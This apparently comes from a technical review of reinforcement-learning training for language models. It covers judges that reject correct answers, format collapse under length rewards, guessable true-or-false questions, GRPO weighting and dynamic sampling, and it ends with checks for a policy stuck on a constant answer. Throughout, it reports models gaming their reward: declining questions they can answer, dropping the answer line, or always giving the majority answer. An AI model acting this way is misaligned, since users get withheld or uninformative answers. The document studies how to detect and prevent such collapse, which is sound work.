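Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered 12 of these correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers. After training, the model declined to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, none of which were in the training data, but only 1% of the capitals of present-day countries. When Yue and Vance prevented it from writing "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had declined to answer.

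To isolate the cause, they fixed the verdicts on all other training questions and changed only those on the twelve right answers:

| Right answers rejected, out of twelve | Known former-state capitals declined, Llama | Known former-state capitals declined, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Chow's threshold roughly explains the jump for Llama. The model got the other five former-state questions wrong, and this grader almost never accepted wrong answers. When the grader rejects none of the twelve, about 12 of 17 answers (71%) earn the reward. When it rejects four, only 8 of 17 (47%) do, and answering no longer earns more on average than declining. The 31% in the first row probably reflects a general tendency to decline, since these runs declined about 62% of all new questions.

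The loss of a category may not show up at all in overall statistics. With a more lenient grader, rejecting all twelve answers instead of none raised the rate at which Llama declined questions about former-state capitals from 5% to 90%. Yet across all new questions, it declined 6% in the runs that lost the category and 8% in the runs that kept it.

When correct answers to every kind of question are at risk of being marked wrong, the model may decline everything. On one dataset, the answer key listed so few acceptable wordings that more than a third of right answers were marked wrong. Four of six Qwen runs ended up declining every question. When forced to answer, these four models also did worse than before training, getting 4% of new questions right compared with 26%.

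Complete collapse was rare, however, with only 31 of the 814 runs declining at least 95% of new questions, even though the strict judges accepted well under half of the answers. A model whose average is below the threshold can collapse, but it may avoid this if it can tell its reliable answers from its guesses.

Yue and Vance changed the verdicts but did not vary the number of questions of each kind. Adding more questions about former states would probably not have helped, because the same judge would have rejected most of those answers too. Having several judges vote did not help, because they tended to reject the same answers.

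Replacing the judge with a fixed answer key did help. Before training, the model answered each question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Models trained this way declined to answer 9–11% of the questions about former-state capitals they had known, and none of the 18 runs collapsed. Their average reward on new questions was about the same as with the real answer key. One of the six combinations of model and dataset needed a threshold higher than 20, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer.

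### When the answer line disappears

A model can omit an answer without having learned to decline. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length, not for correctness. They told the model to end with a line stating "Yes" or "No".

During training, the share of responses with an answer line fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Of the roughly 35 responses that still had an answer, 65.7% were right, compared with 55.6% before training. Those responses are too few to show that the model kept its ability, but the missing lines account for the whole drop in accuracy, since 10.9% of 65.7% is 7.2%.

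Sahoo and Shenk call this a *format collapse* because the length limit may explain it. Responses could have at most 256 tokens, and the average length rose from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half. The reward for length continued to rise beyond what fits within the limit. Many responses probably ended before the answer line. Sahoo and Shenk did not test whether the trained model still gives an answer with a higher limit.

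The "strategic abstention" in the paper's subtitle comes from a proof that never answering is optimal under this reward. The proof assumes that the answer line does not affect the rewarded features. Under that assumption, a long response earns the same reward whether or not it ends with an answer. Declining in a long response therefore earns more only when the alternative is a shorter response, such as a bare "Answer: Yes".

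Sahoo and Shenk did not change the mix of questions, and balancing "Yes" and "No" could not have helped because the reward did not depend on the answer. They propose rewarding correctness, penalizing a missing answer, asking for the answer first, and rewarding length only up to a point well below the limit. They tested none of these changes, and their results come from a single training run.

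## How training teams filter guessable and uninformative questions

Many teams that train reasoning models remove true-or-false questions from their reinforcement learning data or rewrite them so that a guess is unlikely to be right. They also discard questions on which all rollouts earn the same reward. Most of the evidence on these two practices comes from the teams' descriptions of their own data, usually without a comparison run that leaves the filter out.

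### How often a guess pays

A random answer is right half the time on a true-or-false question and a quarter of the time on a question with four options. In a group of eight random answers, at least one is right 99.6% of the time with two options and 90% of the time with four. Hardly any of these groups contain only right answers, so GRPO computes advantages just as it would for a question that the model can sometimes solve.

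If "True" and "False" are correct equally often, lucky guesses of each offset one another and mostly add noise. But if "False" is correct for 75% of the questions, a policy that guesses each answer half the time will find that 75% of its lucky guesses are "False", and these shift it toward "False" across questions.

A constant answer also earns less reward when there are more possible answers. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, counted the answers in the MATH training set and found that always answering 2 would be right on 2.69% of the problems. A policy that solves 5% of them already earns more reward than one that always answers 2. On a balanced true-or-false set, a policy would need an accuracy above 50% to do better than a constant answer.

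### Removing or rewriting the questions

In *Kimi k1.5*, the Kimi Team (2025) excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions from reinforcement learning because a model can get them right through wrong reasoning. It then had a model guess the answers to the remaining questions without reasoning, and removed any question the model got right within eight attempts. The team reports that eight attempts were enough to remove most of the easily guessed questions, but it supports both rules with its own observations rather than a comparison run.

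The guessing test also removes some good questions. If the answer is a whole number from −10 to 10, a model that guesses at random from that range has a 32% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts, however hard the question is.

The test could even create a class imbalance among yes-or-no questions, which the Kimi Team had already excluded. Suppose the guessing model answers "no" in 90% of its attempts. Within eight attempts, it would be right at least once on practically every question whose answer is "no", but on only 57% of those whose answer is "yes". The test would therefore remove practically all the "no" questions from a balanced set, and a model could get the remaining questions right by always answering "yes".

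Rewriting guessable questions preserves more of the data than removing them. In the Tencent project *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) converted multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions into short-answer questions so that the model could not simply guess. The model's score on the 2025 AIME contest rose from 70.9% to 82.8% after training, but the team did not train a version on the original questions, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the conversion.

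Pang, Ouyang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) did the same with finance exams in *FEVO*. They used DeepSeek-R1 to turn multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, sometimes making several questions from the options of one. They then removed questions that were unclear, unsolvable, incomplete or hard to check, which left about 32,000. They also give the risk of guessing as their reason for the conversion, and they report no comparison run to test its effect.

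Turning a four-option question into four true-or-false statements would make the answers easier to guess, because three of the four statements would be false.

Open answers are harder to check than multiple-choice letters. A program has to recognize that 27 cm and 0.27 m are the same length, and Du and colleagues trained a separate model to make such judgments. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by rewriting mathematics problems so that every answer is an integer. One problem had the answer 11 − 2√6. The new version states that the answer has the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. A guess is still unlikely to be right, and the program only has to compare two integers.

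Such rewriting helps only if the reward depends on the correct answers. On the same DAPO problems, a model trained with majority votes ended up answering 1 to every problem.

### Keeping the options

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) defend multiple choice in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*. They argue that converting the questions discards the wrong options, which experts wrote to match common misconceptions. They trained two models on versions of the same questions that differed only in their wrong options, then tested both on questions with ten options. They measured how tempting a wrong option was by its share of the model's wrong answers.

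| Training questions | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, least tempting wrong answer | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Two options, random wrong answer | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Two options, most tempting wrong answer | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| Four options | 56.2% | 48.6% |
| Ten options | 58.6% | 50.1% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the quality of the wrong options matters a great deal and that people overestimate the importance of their number. Their results support the first claim for obviously wrong options, which lowered the Qwen model's score by nearly seven points. But choosing the most tempting wrong option instead of a random one raised scores by less than one point, while going from two options to ten raised them by 6.2 and 3.4 points. They attribute much of the gain from adding options to the match with the test, since models did best when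 training and test questions had the same number of options. None of these comparisons includes an open-ended version of the questions, so they do not show whether converting the questions to that form would have worked better.

Some teams instead turn open questions into multiple-choice ones. *Asking like Socrates* (2025) describes a model for satellite and aerial images that was trained this way. It is one of the few cases with a comparison run, in which training on free-form answers with the same data and settings gave an unstable reward and lower accuracy. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns writing tasks into a choice between two responses, where the correct letter is "A" if the better response comes first and "B" otherwise. The better response has to come first half the time, or one letter becomes the majority class.

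Another option is to require more than a correct choice. The video model in *EVA* (2026) must also identify the relevant frames to earn its reward on multiple-choice questions. If it uses its tools but answers wrongly, it gets a reward of 0.05, well below the 0.20 to 0.25 that a random guess would earn on average.

### When a lucky guess is the only right answer

GRPO gives a correct rollout more weight when few others in its group are correct. In a group with n correct and m incorrect rollouts, each correct one gets an advantage of √(m/n). A lone correct rollout among 16 therefore gets √15, or about 3.87, while a correct rollout in an evenly split group gets 1. A correct guess gets the same weight as a correct derivation. Wang and colleagues call the part of the advantage that comes from guessing *spurious advantage*.

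Guessing can account for a large share of a model's right answers. If a model solves a four-option question by reasoning in 10% of its rollouts and guesses at random in the rest, it is right in 10% + 90% × 25% = 32.5% of all rollouts. Fewer than a third of these right answers come from reasoning.

The figure of 3.87 overstates the effect, because the group contains only one such rollout. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update from a group of G rollouts, k of them right, is √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average right and the average wrong response. This factor is 0.24 for one right rollout out of 16 and 0.50 for eight. If that difference is the same in both groups, the group with one right rollout moves the model about half as much as the evenly split one.

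The remedy from Wang and colleagues, SignBalance, gives every right rollout an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −n/m. In a group with one right rollout and 15 wrong ones, the advantages are +1 and −1/15. They tested it on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, using about 7,500 MATH problems and 16 rollouts per problem. Only the training method differed between runs:

| Test | GRPO | DAPO | SignBalance |
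|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (open answers) | 56.6% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| AQuA (multiple choice) | 29.5% | 36.2% | 35.4% |
| SAT-Math (multiple choice) | 65.6% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Average of eight tests | 34.2% | 36.3% | 36.6% |

SignBalance beat GRPO mainly on tests with few possible answers, which fits the explanation. However, DAPO, which doesn't target guesses, did nearly as well on average. All the SAT-Math scores are multiples of 1/64, so the six-point gain there probably came from only four questions. Wang and colleagues chose each run's best saved version by its average on these same eight tests. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a somewhat different set of tests, the average rose from 42.8% to 43.8%. A 7-billion-parameter search agent averaged 37.8%, against 36.4% for the best of six earlier methods.

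The experiments compare ways of weighting rollouts on the same problems, so they do not test whether removing guessable questions helps. They also do not include training on questions with only two answers, where SignBalance could push the policy further toward a constant answer. Suppose a policy answers "False" in 15 of 16 rollouts on every prompt, and the labels are balanced. The one "True" rollout gets an advantage of −15 when the correct answer is "False", but only +1 when it is "True". By Bay and Yearick's reasoning, the update from a "False" prompt is 15 times as strong as the update from a "True" prompt, so the policy moves further toward "False". Under GRPO, the two updates would cancel. The cap on how far a token's probability can move might weaken this effect but would not reverse it.

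### Discarding uniform groups

A question can also be useless because it is too easy or too hard for the current policy. With *dynamic sampling*, which Yu and colleagues introduced as part of DAPO, the algorithm discards every uniform group and draws new prompts until the batch is full of mixed ones. If the policy is right with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts is uniform is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

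Bay and Yearick applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of groups of eight attempts would be uniform. On 11% of the problems, all 64 attempts had the same outcome, so larger groups would not help on those problems.

Replacing such groups can improve results substantially. Yu and colleagues added five techniques to GRPO one at a time when training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of the five. The model also needed fewer training steps, and total training time hardly changed despite the extra sampling. However, this result comes from one sequence of additions and a test of 30 problems, on which eight points correspond to between two and three problems.

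Dynamic sampling has to draw more samples as the model improves. Pang and colleagues found that the share of groups with only right answers rose to as much as 70%. They therefore used each question's past accuracy to limit how many very easy and very hard questions entered a batch, which made training about 20% faster than standard dynamic sampling. Their "balanced batching" balances difficulty, not the correct answers. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws 12 candidate questions for each place in the batch and leaves the place empty if too few of them have groups with both right and wrong answers.

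### What the filters do to the class shares

Dynamic sampling keeps a prompt only if its group of rollouts contains both right and wrong answers. The filter doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so the share of each answer class among the remaining prompts depends on how the policy currently tends to answer.

Take the 1,000 prompts from the earlier examples, 750 with the answer "False" and 250 with the answer "True", and a policy that says "False" with probability 0.95 on all of them. In groups of eight, about 66% of the "False" prompts are all right and 66% of the "True" prompts are all wrong. Different filters leave very different datasets:

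| Filter | "False" prompts left | "True" prompts left | Share of "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 250 | 75% |
| Drop all-right groups | 252 | 250 | 50% |
| Drop all-wrong groups | 750 | 84 | 90% |
| Drop both, as in dynamic sampling | 252 | 84 | 75% |

When a policy leans toward the majority class, dropping groups of all-correct answers removes majority prompts and happens to balance the data. Dropping groups of all-wrong answers removes the minority prompts, which expose this bias. Dropping both kinds leaves the original imbalance. Du and colleagues deleted only the questions that a model had solved eight times out of eight before training, which is the least risky of these filters for such a policy.

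Dynamic sampling can also speed up a collapse, as it may have done on the readmission task. Suppose the policy says "False" 99% of the time, with groups of 16 and batches of 512 prompts, as in DAPO. The filter raises the number of mixed groups per batch from about 76 to 512, of which about 384 come from "False" prompts. The push toward "False" is still three times as strong as the push toward "True", and nearly seven times as many groups contribute to each update. This is why Zhou and colleagues filled separate quotas for each class after discarding uniform groups.

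An algorithm may also draw a discarded prompt again later, whereas a team that deletes prompts before training loses them permanently. Even prompts the model has solved can be worth keeping. *Where Groups Split* (2026) tests a way to predict which prompts will produce mixed groups. On one set of mostly solved prompts, ordinary dynamic sampling did slightly better than uniform sampling, but adding the prediction canceled the gain. The paper attributes this to down-weighting solved prompts, which takes away practice on questions that are still in the test.

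Dynamic sampling also fails to reveal a constant answer. A group in which every answer is correct looks the same whether the policy solved the problem or says "False" to everything. When Pang and colleagues saw 70% of groups entirely correct, this was probably real progress, since their questions were open-ended. On true-or-false questions where the correct answer is "False" 70% of the time, the same figure could mean that the model was answering "False" to every question.

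### Checks for a constant answer

The usual training curves can easily miss the problem. Yu and colleagues monitored response length, reward, the average probability of the generated tokens, and entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are. None of these separates the prompts by correct answer. Entropy is averaged over all tokens, so a response with 500 varied tokens of reasoning can have high entropy even if its final word never changes. Verma's troubleshooting guide lists rising reward with falling test accuracy as one warning sign. But if the most common answer is the same in the test set and the training data, always giving that answer can raise both reward and test accuracy.

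Four checks cover most of what these curves miss:

1. **Answer shares.** Compare how often the policy gives each answer with how often that answer is correct. Count missing answers and "I don't know" separately.
2. **Accuracy per class.** Compute accuracy separately for the prompts with each correct answer.
3. **Uniform groups per class.** Count all-right and all-wrong groups separately for each correct answer.
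4. **The best constant answer.** Compute the reward of always giving the most common answer and plot it next to the training reward. If a response contains several answers, use the most common complete set.

The table shows the results these checks would give for three policies on the 75/25 mix, with groups of eight. The first policy outputs "False" with probability 0.95 on "False" prompts and 0.05 on "True" prompts. These probabilities are 0.98 and 0.80 for the second policy, and both are 0.99 for the third.

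| Check | Reads the prompt | Leans toward "False" | Nearly constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "False" among the policy's answers (75% correct) | 72.5% | 93.5% | 99% |
| Accuracy on "False" prompts | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Accuracy on "True" prompts | 95% | 20% | 1% |
| All-right groups on "False" prompts | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| All-wrong groups on "True" prompts | 0% | 17% | 92% |
| Uniform groups overall | 66% | 68% | 92% |
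| Overall accuracy (best constant answer: 75%) | 95% | 78.5% | 74.5% |

The second policy shows why a team needs more than one check. It still earns more than the best constant answer, and its overall share of uniform groups almost matches that of the policy that reads the prompt. But it gets only 20% of the "True" prompts right, and all-wrong groups are starting to appear on those prompts. This is the time to intervene, because most groups on "True" prompts are still mixed, and training on them can correct the policy.

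A policy can match the true shares of each answer and still be guessing. If 75% of the correct answers are "False", a policy that answers "False" at random 75% of the time matches those shares but gets only 25% of the "True" prompts right.

Teams that use dynamic sampling should run these checks before discarding any groups, because the filter removes the all-wrong groups on minority prompts. The number of candidates needed to fill a batch is another useful signal, although it also rises when training goes well. With the sampling in *ReToolSQL*, a policy that gave the same one of two possible answers 99.9% of the time would fill only about a fifth of the batch.

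A fixed, held-out set of labeled prompts makes the figures comparable across training steps. With 200 prompts per class and one answer to each, a per-class accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a drop from 95% to 20% would be far larger than sampling error. Teams that train with majority votes or self-grading need such a set even more.
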